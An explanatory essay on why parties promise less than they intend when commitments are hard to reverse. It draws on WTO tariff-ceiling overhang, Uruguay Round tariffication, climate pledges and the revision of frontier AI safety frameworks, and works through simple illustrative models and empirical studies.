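# Binding overhang and under-pledging: why parties promise less than they intend when promises are hard to take back

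## Why a party might promise less than it intends to do

In 2024 Jamaica charged an average tariff of 8.5% on imports from other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its commitments to those members allowed an average of up to 49.9%, according to the WTO's *Jamaica* profile.

Jamaica had promised its trading partners much less than it was giving them. Similarly, a government may announce a smaller cut in emissions than its own officials expect, and a company may publish a target that it is already close to meeting. One explanation is that promises are easier to strengthen than to take back, so a cautious party starts low and keeps the difference in reserve. But governments and companies also sometimes promise more than they deliver, and a good explanation should account for that too.

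Much of the vocabulary comes from trade. The bound level is the level a party has committed itself to, such as a maximum tariff or a minimum safeguard. Practice is what the party actually does, which for tariffs is the applied rate. The overhang is the gap between the two when practice is better than the commitment requires. The World Bank calls it "binding overhang" in *Types of Tariffs*, and trade specialists also call it "water in the tariff" (Bond (2022), *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*). A tariff commitment is a ceiling, so better practice lies below it, while a safeguard or an emissions cut is a floor, so better practice lies above it. A "higher" pledge here means a more demanding one in either case.

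A one-way rule, or ratchet, is a rule or strong expectation that a party may strengthen a commitment but not weaken it. WTO members may raise and lower their tariffs below the ceiling they have committed to. If a member exceeds it, the World Bank explains, the others can bring a dispute, and if the member does not back down, they can seek compensation by raising their own tariffs. The legal, financial or reputational penalty a party faces for breaking or weakening a commitment is its cost of retreat.

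Under-pledging means committing to less than one expects or intends to do. Over-pledging means committing to more than one expects to do, or turns out to be willing to do. Overhang depends only on what a party did, not on what it expected or intended, so it can appear without under-pledging, for instance when a party does better than it thought it would.

The frontier safety frameworks that AI developers now publish raise the same questions. In these documents, developers of the most capable AI models say which dangerous capabilities they test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards they will apply if they find them. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) found that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft,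 and that all twelve frameworks provided for their own revision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Developers seldom state the bound level as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company has kept them. Vague commitments also make any overhang hard to measure.

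### Three motives for slack, and one thing that resembles it

Insurance against future shocks is the most familiar motive. Governments want secure access to foreign markets, but they also expect that some domestic industry will one day demand protection. A ceiling above the current tariff lets them respond without breaking a promise. *Tariff binding and overhang* (Beshkar, Bond and Rho, 2015) presents a formal model of this motive, in which the political weight of import-competing producers changes over time and only the government concerned can observe the change. Its partners cannot write a treaty that allows a high tariff only when the pressure is real, because the government would always have reason to say that it was. The compromise is a ceiling that leaves the government room to respond to shocks while limiting the harm to foreign exporters.

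An escape clause lets a party depart from a commitment in stated circumstances without breaking it. It offers similar insurance to slack and could in principle replace it. World trade rules contain one for industries that a surge of imports has seriously injured. Bond considers it a poor safety valve, partly because WTO dispute rulings have overturned many of the measures governments took under it. A party that doubts it can rely on its escape clause has more reason to build slack into the commitment itself.

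Bargaining credit can give a party reason to promise less than it intends even when it faces no uncertainty. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, developing countries earned credit toward the negotiating target for binding their tariffs, even at ceilings far above the rates they charged. A government that could earn credit for a 50% ceiling had little reason to offer 10%. A high ceiling may also be useful in the next round, since the government can present a cut from 50% to 30% as a concession without changing the tariff it charges.

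Bargaining can also push pledges up. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, give the example of a government that thinks a 10% emissions cut is realistic but announces 10 to 20%, depending on foreign finance. The upper part of that range is a conditional pledge, which applies only if something else happens, so the government can advertise an ambition it may never have to act on.

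A party may also fear that today's pledge will become the minimum for later ones. A company can be quite sure of meeting this year's target and still hesitate to announce it, because critics will judge next year's target against it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third major version of Anthropic's framework, describes this motive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he had always seen the original policy as a first version to improve on, and that it frustrated him when people treated any loosening as dishonourable. Had he foreseen that attitude, he says, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first design. He states the motive clearly, but his account is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have published in 2023, because he was writing in hindsight and defending a retreat.

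Different motives for under-pledging call for different remedies. If promises were easier to take back, a party would have little need to promise less as insurance and little reason to fear that its promise would become a floor, but it might still hold back concessions to trade later. A dependable escape clause would help a party deal with shocks, but it would help much less with an audience that treats every revision as a betrayal.

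Low ambition is different from slack. A country that promises to cut emissions by 5% and plans to cut them by 5% has left no slack, even if the target is unambitious. Tørstad and Wiborg define ambition as the distance between a pledge and what the state would have done without the agreement, so a pledge can be unambitious and still be an honest forecast. Baselines, the projected or historical levels from which parties count promised reductions, make the two harder to tell apart. If the projection is inflated, a government can promise a large cut while planning to do almost nothing. Low ambition and slack also call for different responses. Pressure or money may raise a low ambition, but a party that plans to do more than it promises needs a reason to reveal its plans.

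### A small model of the choice

The following model is an invented illustration, and its numbers come from no published study. A party must announce a pledge *b* before it knows what its practice *x* will be. It thinks *x* equally likely to land anywhere between 40 and 100, so its expected practice is 70. Each unit pledged earns 1 unit of credit from voters, customers or treaty partners. If practice falls below the pledge, the party has to miss the pledge or withdraw part of it, and each unit of shortfall or withdrawal costs *k*. The expected payoff is then

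*b* − *k* × E[max(*b* − *x*, 0)],

where E stands for the average over all the values that practice might take.

Suppose the party considers raising its pledge by one more small unit. The extra unit brings in 1 for certain. It costs *k*, but only if practice turns out to be below *b*. Call the probability of that F(*b*). The party should keep raising the pledge as long as *k* × F(*b*) is less than 1, and stop when the two are equal. The best pledge therefore satisfies

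F(*b*) = 1/*k*.

With practice spread evenly between 40 and 100, F(*b*) is (*b* − 40)/60, and the best pledge is *b* = 40 + 60/*k*.

The first case is a pledge that the party can easily rewrite, with *k* = 1.25. Then 1/*k* is 0.8 and the best pledge is 40 + 48 = 88, which is 18 above expected practice. The party will fall short four times in five, but it still pledges 88 because the penalty for each unit of shortfall is only slightly larger than the credit for pledging that unit.

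Now suppose the cost of retreat rises to *k* = 4, while the party's plans and abilities stay the same. Then 1/*k* is 0.25 and the best pledge is 40 + 15 = 55, with an expected overhang of 15. Keeping the pledge at 88 would give an expected payoff of 11.2, compared with 47.5 from pledging 55.

The turning point is *k* = 2, where the party pledges exactly what it expects to do. Below *k* = 1, the party will promise without limit, because each unit it promises gains the party more than it could lose. The table adds a party with the same expected practice of 70 but a narrower range, 60 to 80.

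| Cost of retreat, *k* | Chance of falling short, 1/*k* | Best pledge if practice is 40–100 | Best pledge if practice is 60–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 88 | 76 |
| 2 | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 25% | 55 | 65 |

Uncertainty about its future practice moves a party's pledge further in the direction that the penalty for retreating already pushes it. A party that knew its practice would be 70 would pledge 70 at any *k* above 1. An uncertain party leaves slack even though it cares only about averages, so the slack does not depend on risk aversion.

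Tørstad and Wiborg reach a similar result for climate pledges with a slightly different model. A state dislikes missing its pledge and also dislikes pledging less than it could have done, and a weight, Ω, measures how bad the miss is relative to pledging too little. If Ω is above 1, more uncertainty about what the state can achieve leads it to pledge less, which they call prudence. If Ω is below 1, more uncertainty leads it to pledge more. At Ω = 1 the two errors are equally bad. This corresponds to *k* = 2 in the illustration above, where promising a unit too many loses 2 but earns 1, for a net loss of 1, and promising a unit too few forgoes a gain of 1.

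Whether real governments sit above or below that line is debatable. The Paris Agreement on climate change has no material penalties for missing a pledge, which suggests that governments can back out fairly easily. Tørstad and Wiborg counter that countries are certain to have their performance reviewed but not certain to be rewarded for looking ambitious. In their survey experiment in five democracies, the likelihood of compliance affected public support for climate agreements more strongly than ambition did. That gives elected governments some reason to pledge cautiously, though other scholars they cite expect the rewards of ambitious pledging to matter more.

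### Why the freedom to raise a pledge favours a low start

The analysis so far assumes that the party pledges only once. If it can raise the pledge later, starting low has even less of a downside. The reasoning goes back to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 analysed the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Development is irreversible, and nobody knows until the second period whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved.

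Developing now can't be undone, while waiting lets the decision-maker pick the better use once the facts are in. The expected second-period benefit of waiting is therefore E[max(preserve, develop)], the average benefit from choosing the better use in each case. An analyst who ignores the chance to learn would compare the average benefit of each use today and take the larger, max(E[preserve], E[develop]). The first value is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value of waiting.

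The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest whose value is not yet known. An owner who commits today to preserving it for good gets 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. An owner who preserves it for now and decides later can still get the 320, but can clear the forest if it turns out not to be valuable and get 140 instead of 60.

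Under a one-way rule a high pledge resembles development, and a low pledge resembles waiting. The illustration can take this in with one change. Let half of the credit arrive before the party learns its practice and half afterwards, and let the party raise its pledge for free once it knows. An extra unit in the opening pledge still earns its first half for certain. It adds the second half only when practice turns out to be below the pledge, because otherwise the party would have raised the pledge to that level anyway. The condition for the best opening pledge becomes

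½ + ½F(*b*) = *k* × F(*b*), or F(*b*) = 1/(2*k* − 1).

If the party can start low and raise its pledge later, the best opening pledge drops from 55 to about 49 at *k* = 4, and from 88 to 80 at *k* = 1.25. Because 80 is still well above expected practice, a party that can retreat easily still over-pledges.

Fisher stresses that the option to wait has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. Once the party in the illustration knows its practice, it raises any pledge that was too low and collects the remaining credit, and the overhang disappears. An overhang that lasts for decades therefore needs further explanation. Perhaps practice never stops being uncertain, or perhaps nobody offers much for raising a pledge.

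### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is that a pledge may change practice. The model assumes that a pledge is only a prediction of *x* and has no effect on it, but people often make commitments to force themselves to act. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's framework did this for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around an AI model's safeguards. He thinks the company made its models more robust against certain dangerous uses than it would have without something like the framework, because the written goal brought together teams with other priorities. This is one insider's judgment, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

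If pledging less also leads a party to do less, slack does more harm than the overhang suggests. A developer might strain to meet a pledge of 80 and reach 75, but settle for 60 if it had pledged only 55. Observers would record a broken promise at 75 and an overhang at 60, although 75 is the better conduct.

The model also treats credit as constant, though an audience may well give less credit to a pledge it expects the party to miss. It leaves out the effect of one party's pledge on what others promise. It assigns the same penalty to quietly missing a pledge as to openly revising it, which is doubtful for a company whose published policy reserves the right to make changes.

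This explanation also leaves out vagueness. A party that would find it hard to retreat from a pledge can pledge less, or it can word the pledge so loosely that nobody can establish a breach. Tørstad and Wiborg distinguish honest uncertainty about what a state can do from strategic ambiguity, their term for deliberately blurring a pledge. In their theory, honest uncertainty lowers a prudent state's pledge, while strategic ambiguity mostly makes it harder to see whether the state has complied. A rule that made retreat harder might therefore produce vague commitments instead of low ones.

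### How to tell deliberate slack from good luck

A party can do more than it pledged without having deliberately held back. At *k* = 2 the party in the illustration promises exactly what it expects to do, and it still beats its pledge half the time. Even the party that over-pledges at 88 beats its pledge one time in five. Practice can also improve later for reasons unrelated to the pledge. After the Uruguay Round, many governments cut their applied tariffs on their own initiative without binding the cuts, which added to an overhang they may not have planned.

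The most direct evidence that a party deliberately promised less than it intended is a record from the time, such as an internal forecast or negotiating brief, showing that it expected to do more than it pledged. Later recollections are weaker evidence, especially from someone with a decision to defend.

It helps to know whether a party's practice was already better than its pledge when it made the pledge. Beshkar and colleagues found that applied tariffs were below the new ceilings in 69% of tariff lines immediately after the WTO agreement took effect in 1995. Governments knew their own tariffs, so poor forecasting cannot explain the gap. But the gap does not reveal their motive, because a government would leave the same gap whether it wanted insurance or sought credit for a promise that required little of it.

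Comparisons across countries are harder to interpret. Tørstad and Wiborg found that ambiguous Paris pledges were less ambitious than precise ones, and that the pattern was stronger among democracies, where breaking a promise should hurt a government more at home. Both findings are consistent with governments pledging cautiously. However, the data don't show what each government would have pledged if it had been certain what it could deliver, and a government with a vague and modest pledge may intend to do little.

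An experiment can remove that doubt by varying the rule. The experimenter randomly assigns players to groups that can lower their contributions later or to groups that cannot, then compares their opening offers. If the groups that cannot lower their contributions consistently offer less at the start, the rule caused the difference.

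## How tariff ceilings came to stand above the tariffs charged

Nobody assigns tariff rules to countries at random, so the evidence from trade is less clean than an experiment's, but the records are good. Since 1997, WTO members have had to report every year the maximum duty they have promised not to exceed on each product and the duty they actually charge.

### What a binding commits a government to

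A tariff binding is an entry in the schedule that each member submits at the end of a negotiation. The schedule gives a maximum duty, the bound rate, for every product on which the member is willing to commit itself. As Finger and Schuknecht (1999) explain in *Market Access Advances and Retreats*, the member is then legally obliged not to charge more. The ceiling protects exporters in all member countries, including those that took no part in bargaining over it. If a product is not in the schedule, its tariff is unbound and the government may charge any rate.

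A government may raise a tariff up to its ceiling with minimal notice to other members and no compensation, as Bown points out in *What's Left for the WTO?* (2016).

Raising the ceiling itself is harder. Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governs trade in goods, obliges a government that wants to do so to negotiate with the member to which it first granted the concession and with the product's main suppliers. They will want lower tariffs on other products in return. If they do not get enough, the government can still raise the ceiling, but they may retaliate by withdrawing concessions of their own.

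The European Union (EU) recently had to renegotiate its steel tariff ceilings under Article XXVIII, because it has almost no overhang and could not raise its duties without exceeding them. HSF Kramer's *The new EU proposal for regulating iron and steel import* (2025), a law firm's briefing, predicted that many countries would claim negotiating rights and that the talks would be complex and lengthy. The new regime took effect on 1 July 2026, with a duty-free quota of 18.3 million tonnes a year and a 50% tariff on anything above it. In an explanation republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the European Commission said that it took account of agreements in principle reached in the talks when it divided the quota among suppliers. The EU thus appears to have compensated suppliers for the higher ceiling partly with quota shares.

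A government could also charge more than its bound rate and wait for someone to object. The WTO has no inspectors to catch this, so it relies on exporters to notice the overcharge and ask their own government to bring a case. Finger and Schuknecht found that by March 1999 members had brought only one such case. Many governments had set their ceilings so high that they had little occasion to exceed them, so the lack of cases may not mean that they took their bindings seriously.

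### Credit for high ceilings

Developing countries increased the share of their product lines that were bound from 21% before the Uruguay Round (1986–1994) to 73% after it, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Tariffs and Customs* (2025). Developed countries went from 78% to 99%. Much of the increase in developing countries came from a decision to accept bindings that did not lower anyone's tariff.

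GATT's *Mid-Term Meeting* (1989) records that ministers, halfway through the talks, wanted many more bindings, "including bindings at ceiling levels", to make trade more secure and predictable. They also agreed that negotiators should work out how to give credit for bindings. Credit mattered because countries were under pressure to show results. No rule required any member to cut its tariffs by a set amount, but Finger and Schuknecht report that a frequently mentioned target was a cut of one third for developed countries and one quarter for developing ones.

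The choice of baseline made the target easier to meet. For tariffs that were still unbound, ministers set the baseline at the rate normally charged in September 1986. Many developing countries then cut their tariffs substantially on their own initiative during the talks, often under reform programmes supported by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

For example, a country might have charged 40% on imported shoes in September 1986, reduced the duty to 20% by 1993, and then offered to bind it at 30%. That offer would count as a cut of one quarter from the 1986 rate, enough to meet the target. Yet it would not lower the duty exporters faced, and the government could still raise that duty by half, from 20% to 30%.

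The accounting was even looser in practice. Finger and Schuknecht describe continuing imprecision about which date should count as "before" and how to treat cuts a country had already made. A government could argue for a method that gave it a good case for credit.

### Turning farm barriers into tariffs

Agriculture needed an extra step because governments had protected their farmers largely through quotas, import bans and levies that moved with the world price, which a tariff ceiling does little to restrain. The Uruguay Round required governments to replace nearly all such barriers with ordinary tariffs, a conversion known as tariffication. The starting tariff for each product was to be the gap between its domestic price and the world price in 1986–88.

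Developed countries agreed to cut their farm tariffs by an average of 36% over six years, and each tariff by at least 15%. Developing countries agreed to an average cut of 24% over ten years, with a minimum of 10% for each tariff, and the least developed countries did not have to make any cuts. Martin and Winters (1996), in *An Economic Assessment of the Uruguay Round Agreement on Agriculture*, argue that these percentages overstate the actual cuts because the starting levels were often inflated.

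World food prices were very low in 1986–88, which made the gap between domestic and world prices unusually wide. Some governments then bound their tariffs above even that gap, which critics called "dirty tariffication". Developing countries that had never bound a tariff could also declare a ceiling unrelated to any earlier level of protection. Bangladesh offered a uniform 200% and Nigeria bound most of its farm tariffs at 150%, while Bolivia chose 40% and Madagascar 30%.

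Sugar in the EU shows how the conversion worked. Swinbank (2004), in *Dirty Tariffication Revisited*, reconstructs the calculation for white sugar in ecu, the accounting currency that preceded the euro:

- The EU put its domestic price in 1986–88 at 719 ecu a tonne and the world price at 195.
- The starting tariff was the difference, 524 ecu, or about 269% of the world price.
- The EU promised to cut it by 20%, to 419 ecu, by 2000.

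Both tariffs, 524 and 419, appear in the European Communities' *Schedule LXXX*, the list that made the commitment binding.

Until the end of June 1995, the EU charged a variable levy on imported sugar. The levy had fallen as world prices recovered, and on its last day it was 423 ecu. The tariff that replaced it the next day was 507 ecu, a fifth higher. When the EU completed its promised 20% reduction five years later, the tariff was only 1% below the levy's final level.

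The World Bank economist Merlinda Ingco thought that many rich countries had manipulated their figures. Her study, *Agricultural trade liberalization in the Uruguay Round* (1995), concluded that new farm tariffs in most of them gave more protection than the barriers they replaced. According to Martin and Winters, she found that the EU had inflated its tariffs in six of seven major product groups, the United States in five of nine, and Japan in none. She put the EU's declared tariff on sugar at 297%, compared with a true price gap of 234%.

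Swinbank could not reproduce the 297%. He found that the EU had overstated its domestic price by about 10 ecu, which inflated the tariff by roughly 2%, and he wondered whether the cause was merely "sloppy arithmetic". The EU had also announced years earlier that it would use its official support price plus 10%, though he left open whether that formula followed the negotiating guidelines. His argument covers only sugar, and Ingco's findings for other products may well be correct. For sugar, though, most of the excess in the tariff came from the choice of years. Ingco estimated an average price gap of 150% over 1979–93, far below the 234% she calculated for 1986–88.

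Setting tariff ceilings above existing tariffs reduced the gains from the Uruguay Round's farm reforms. Martin and Winters cite an estimate by the economists Ian Goldin and Dominique van der Mensbrugghe that the reforms as signed were worth $48 billion, but would have been worth $137 billion if the agreed cuts had started from the protection that existed before the Round and exemptions had not weakened the limits on farm subsidies.

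An inflated ceiling does not always leave an overhang. The EU charged the new sugar tariff, so its applied tariff rose along with its ceiling. The 1986–88 baseline hid how unambitious the EU's commitment was. In developing countries, the tariffs in force were more often well below the high farm ceilings.

Governments obtained an escape clause as well as high ceilings for the converted agricultural products. The special safeguard provisions let them add a duty on top of the bound tariff when, for example, the price of an imported consignment falls far enough. The EU reserved this right for sugar.

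### Slack at signing and slack that came later

Overhang statistics combine the effects of two decisions, where to set the ceiling and whether to cut the tariff later. In the shoe example, the government agreed to a 30% ceiling in 1994 while charging 20%, which left an overhang of 10 points. If it cuts the duty to 12% ten years later and leaves the ceiling alone, the overhang grows to 18 points. The original 10 points are under-pledging if the government expected, when it signed, to keep charging about 20%. The other 8 are not evidence of its intentions in 1994, unless it was already planning the cut.

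Finger and Schuknecht provide the best evidence on the slack that governments chose at signing. They compared the tariff cuts that eight developing countries had made since 1986 with the part of those cuts that each country bound in the Uruguay Round. They measured a cut by how much it let a foreign exporter lower the price buyers pay. If a country halves a 40% tariff, for instance, a product that cost its buyers $140 can sell for $120, about 14% less.

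On this measure Mexico's cuts were worth 27%, but it bound only 8%, less than a third of the total. Chile bound 39% of its cuts, Brazil 47% and Venezuela only 12%. The average for the group, weighted by imports, was also 39%. These governments had already made the cuts, so they chose to promise less than they were doing. Some may have doubted that the new tariffs would last, in which case the gap overstates how far they under-pledged.

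India was the exception, having bound 82% of its cuts. Yet 47% of its products have a ceiling more than 25 percentage points above the tariff charged, according to data for 1996–2020 in *Non-tariff Measures vs. Tariffs* (Kuenzel 2024). Some of this overhang dates from the Round, when India set high ceilings on farm products such as wheat. But farm goods make up a minority of product lines, so much of the gap probably opened later, as India lowered its tariffs without lowering its ceilings.

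Other countries did the same. Bacchetta and Piermartini (2011), in *The Value of Bindings*, tracked applied tariffs in up to 97 countries a year between 1996 and 2009. Governments cut more tariffs than they raised in every year-to-year comparison except 2007–08, when the financial crisis was beginning. Between 2006 and 2007, for example, they cut about 31,500 tariffs and raised about 10,300. The increases show that governments sometimes use their freedom to reverse a cut.

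Kuenzel's averages give a rough idea of how much the later cuts contributed. The overhang averaged about 18 points across his 97 countries over the whole period. Applied tariffs fell by about 0.2 points a year, while the average change in bound rates was zero to two decimal places. Over 24 years, that adds about 5 points to the overhang, so to average 18 it would have started at around 16. The calculation is crude, because countries enter and leave the data at different times, but it suggests that most of the overhang was there from the beginning.

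A government that has cut its tariff below its ceiling can lower the ceiling to match whenever it wants, but very few have done so except as part of a bargain. In one such bargain, 43 governments had agreed by the autumn of 1997 to eliminate tariffs on computers, semiconductors and other information technology, which accounted for more than a tenth of world trade in goods. Each could point to what the others were giving up. No comparable deal has followed across the full range of products, and at the end of 2015 Bown described the general round of talks that began in 2001 as "seemingly dead".

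### How large the gap is

Beshkar and colleagues found that applied tariffs were below the ceiling in 69% of tariff lines, but this figure counts every product in every country once, so buttons imported by Barbados weigh as much as cars imported by the United States. Finger and Schuknecht weighted by trade and found bound rates above applied rates on only 22% of imports. The share was 37% for developing countries and 19% for developed ones. After the Uruguay Round, developing countries had an average bound rate of 25.2% and an average applied rate of 13.3%. Developed countries had averages of 3.5% and 2.6%.

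Much of the difference between 69% and 22% comes from the largest importers, which left almost no room between their tariffs and their ceilings. Beshkar and colleagues found virtually every tariff in the United States, the EU and Japan at its ceiling. In contrast, 17% of countries had no tariff at its ceiling.

Kuenzel's figures show that overhang varies widely between members. Each row gives the share of a member's products at each size of overhang, for the years between 1996 and 2020 for which he had data.

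| Member | No overhang | Up to 10 points | 10 to 25 points | Over 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| European Union | 94% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| China | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Brazil | 5% | 16% | 66% | 14% |
| Chile | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| India | 13% | 9% | 31% | 47% |
| Jamaica | 1% | 4% | 11% | 84% |

One study found 33 WTO members whose tariff ceilings are at least 25 percentage points above their applied tariffs for most products. Bown finds 45 countries, home to more than 2.4 billion people, whose ceilings are on average over 15 percentage points above their applied tariffs. He calculates that these countries could raise their tariffs by an average of 400% without owing compensation.

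More recent averages fit the same pattern. Trade Treasury Payments' *Bound tariff vs applied tariffs in developed vs developing countries* (2025), drawing on that year's edition of the official *World Tariff Profiles*, gives average bound and applied rates of 31.4% and 13.4% for Brazil, and 10.0% and 7.5% for China. Brazil's average applied rate is therefore 18 percentage points below its average bound rate, while China's is 2.5 points below.

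Statistics on overhang leave out unbound products, those for which a country has promised no tariff ceiling. Bown counts 25 long-standing WTO members, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, that have left more than two thirds of their manufactured imports unbound. Cameroon charges an average tariff of 17.9% but has bound only 0.2% of its tariffs, so the statistics cover almost none of them.

All these members would have to negotiate under Article XXVIII to raise a ceiling, yet the United States and China have little or no slack, so the difficulty of retreat is not enough to produce it. China joined in 2001, after existing members had bargained with it over the terms of entry, and could not get the credit that the Uruguay Round gave for high ceilings. The rule may make slack attractive, but a country's ability to keep any also depends on what its partners will accept.

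### Services

Governments make a different kind of commitment for services such as banking, telecommunications and transport, which are not subject to tariffs at a border. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a WTO treaty that also came out of the Uruguay Round, each member lists the sectors it will open and the restrictions it reserves the right to keep. A government might allow foreigners to own all of a local bank but promise to allow only 49%. The difference of 51 percentage points is overhang, like the gap between a tariff ceiling and the tariff charged.

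Binding overhang is harder to measure for services than for tariffs. A limit on ownership and a cap on the number of licences have no common unit, so researchers have to score each restriction by judgement. The World Bank economists Ingo Borchert, Batshur Gootiiz and Aaditya Mattoo compared countries' services commitments with the policies in force and found that many commitments guaranteed foreign firms less access than they already had.

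## Why governments keep the slack and what the ceilings still achieve

Governments can see one another's tariffs and ceilings, so they could easily propose that every member lower its ceilings to the rates it already charges. No importer would have to cut a tariff. Beshkar and colleagues argue that WTO members did not do this in 1995 because some governments value the room below the ceiling more than their trading partners would value its removal.

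### How a loose ceiling can suit both sides

The model covers one imported product. The importing government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and domestic producers, but it counts a dollar of producers' profit as 1 + θ dollars. The number θ represents political pressure for protection. It varies at random, and only the government observes it.

Two other numbers stay fixed. The first, η, measures how wasteful protection is at home, and it is higher when buyers respond strongly to prices and when imports are large relative to domestic output. The other, ω, is the country's market power as a buyer, meaning how far foreign suppliers lower their price when the country buys less from them. A government with no treaty to restrain it would charge

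*t*ᴺ = (ηω + θ) / (η − θ),

while the tariff that gives the two governments the highest combined payoff is

*t*ᴱ = θ / (η − θ).

Both tariffs rise with political pressure. The gap between them exists because a large importer can push part of a tariff's cost onto foreign suppliers and has no reason to care about their loss. The gap disappears if ω is zero, because a country too small to affect world prices can't shift the cost this way. Its partners therefore have little to gain from restraining it.

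The government's partners cannot check θ, so the treaty sets a ceiling, *t*ᴮ, instead of requiring the government to charge *t*ᴱ. The government charges *t*ᴺ when that is below the ceiling and *t*ᴮ otherwise.

Raising the ceiling slightly changes nothing when pressure is low, since the government would charge less anyway. It matters only when the ceiling holds the tariff down. In those cases a higher tariff gives domestic producers extra profit, which the government values at a premium of θ, but it also wastes η*t*ᴮ/(1 + *t*ᴮ) for each dollar of that profit. The best ceiling balances the two:

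η × *t*ᴮ/(1 + *t*ᴮ) = E[θ | θ > θᴮ],

where θᴮ is the pressure at which the government first hits the ceiling. The right-hand side is the average pressure in the cases where the ceiling holds the tariff down.

Market power lowers the best tariff ceiling. A large importer wants a high tariff even when its producers aren't pressing for protection, so it reaches any given ceiling more often and under less political pressure. The table uses invented numbers in these formulas, with η = 2 and political pressure equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.4.

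| Market power, ω | Tariff wanted under no pressure | Tariff wanted under most pressure | Best ceiling | Time spent at the ceiling | Average overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 16% | 9.1 points |
| 0.05 | 5% | 31.3% | 18.8% | 42% | 4.1 points |
| 0.10 | 10% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 89% | 0.1 points |
| 0.15 | 15% | 43.8% | 11.1% | 100% | none |

The small importer in the top row charges about 13% on average under a ceiling of 22.5%, so it does promise less than it delivers. But its partners lose little from this, and the importer gains a good deal from being able to respond when pressure is high. Slack of this kind is part of an efficient bargain rather than evasion.

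"Efficient" here refers to the combined payoffs of governments, which give extra weight to producers' profits. Consumers who pay the higher tariff might prefer a tighter ceiling. In the model, the efficient ceiling is also never above the highest tariff the government would ever want, so the model is hard to use as a justification for ceilings like the 200% that Bangladesh offered for farm products.

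### What the tariff data support

Beshkar and colleagues tested the model on 108 WTO members, using tariffs from 2007, when nearly all the original members had finished phasing in their commitments and the financial crisis had not yet disturbed trade. They measured market power mainly by a country's share of world imports of each product.

Low tariffs increase imports, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect when using import shares. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the import share that they could predict from other information, such as whether the product is differentiated, like clothing, or standardised, like wheat, and found a stronger relationship.

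Moving from the median import share to the 75th percentile lowers the expected ceiling by about 4.4 percentage points. The paper describes this as 15% of the median ceiling, but its summary table gives a median of 25%, so the reduction would be nearly 18% of the median. The 15% figure fits the mean ceiling, which is 28.9%.

A more demanding test separates products whose tariff had always been at the ceiling from those that had some overhang. In the model, market power affects the ceiling only for products with overhang, because a country whose tariff is always at the ceiling already has so much market power that more makes no difference, as in the bottom row of the table. In the data, market power had a clear effect on ceilings for products with overhang and no significant effect for the others, as the model predicts.

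The evidence on political pressure is weaker. The researchers had no measure of how pressure varied across industries, so they used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of national political instability, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Each additional point was associated with a ceiling roughly 3 to 4 percentage points higher. Among developing countries alone, however, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. The evidence for the insurance motive is therefore weakest in the countries that have most of the world's overhang. The index may partly explain this, since it combines economic distress with vulnerability to unrest and does not distinguish constant pressure from pressure that comes and goes.

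The result for market power may also have a simpler explanation. Exporters care most about large markets, so their governments may have pressed large importers hard and let small ones choose their own ceilings. That would produce the same pattern without anyone weighing flexibility against harm. Countries that joined the WTO after its founding have significantly lower ceilings, other things equal. This suggests that bargaining strength matters, since a country's need for insurance in the model doesn't depend on when it joined.

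### Other reasons for a loose ceiling

The economists Henrik Horn, Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger argue that governments may prefer a ceiling even without private information, simply because a more detailed contract takes a lot of work to write. If both sides could see that a steel industry was in trouble, they would still have to define "trouble" for thousands of products, in terms that a dispute panel could apply. A single maximum rate avoids that work and leaves the importer free to charge less when times are good.

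This theory and the private-information model predict much the same tariffs but imply different remedies. Making agreements easier to draft would reduce contracting costs, but it wouldn't stop a government from exaggerating its troubles unless outsiders could also check its account.

Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare offer another theory, based on lobbying. If a treaty fixed the tariff exactly, producers would have no reason to pay politicians to keep it high. A ceiling leaves the government free to set a lower tariff, so producers must keep contributing to prevent a cut. The theory explains why governments might prefer a ceiling to a fixed rate, but Beshkar and colleagues point out that it cannot explain overhang, because it predicts that the government always sets the tariff at the ceiling.

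The Uruguay Round gave governments credit for high ceilings, which explains the highest ones better than the desire for insurance does. That credit is a weaker explanation for why governments still keep the slack decades later, unless they are saving it for a future round of talks.

*How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) argues that governments must give something up both to obtain flexibility and to use it, so having more is not always better. That would help explain why countries differ so much in how much they have.

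### Whether a loose ceiling restrains anyone

When a government charges a 10% tariff under a 30% ceiling, the ceiling protects exporters from tariffs above 30% but doesn't lower the tariff they currently face. Suppose that without a ceiling the government would charge 10% in half of all years and 50% in the rest. The ceiling cuts the 50% tariff to 30%, which lowers the average tariff from 30% to 20% and makes it vary less.

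Joseph Francois and Will Martin, whose work Bacchetta and Piermartini summarise, showed that the economic cost of a tariff rises with the sum of its variance and the square of its average. In this example the sum falls from 1,300 to 500. When Francois and Martin applied this to wheat, they found fairly large gains even though rich countries had set their ceilings well above their past average protection. In the EU, about half the gain came from reduced variability.

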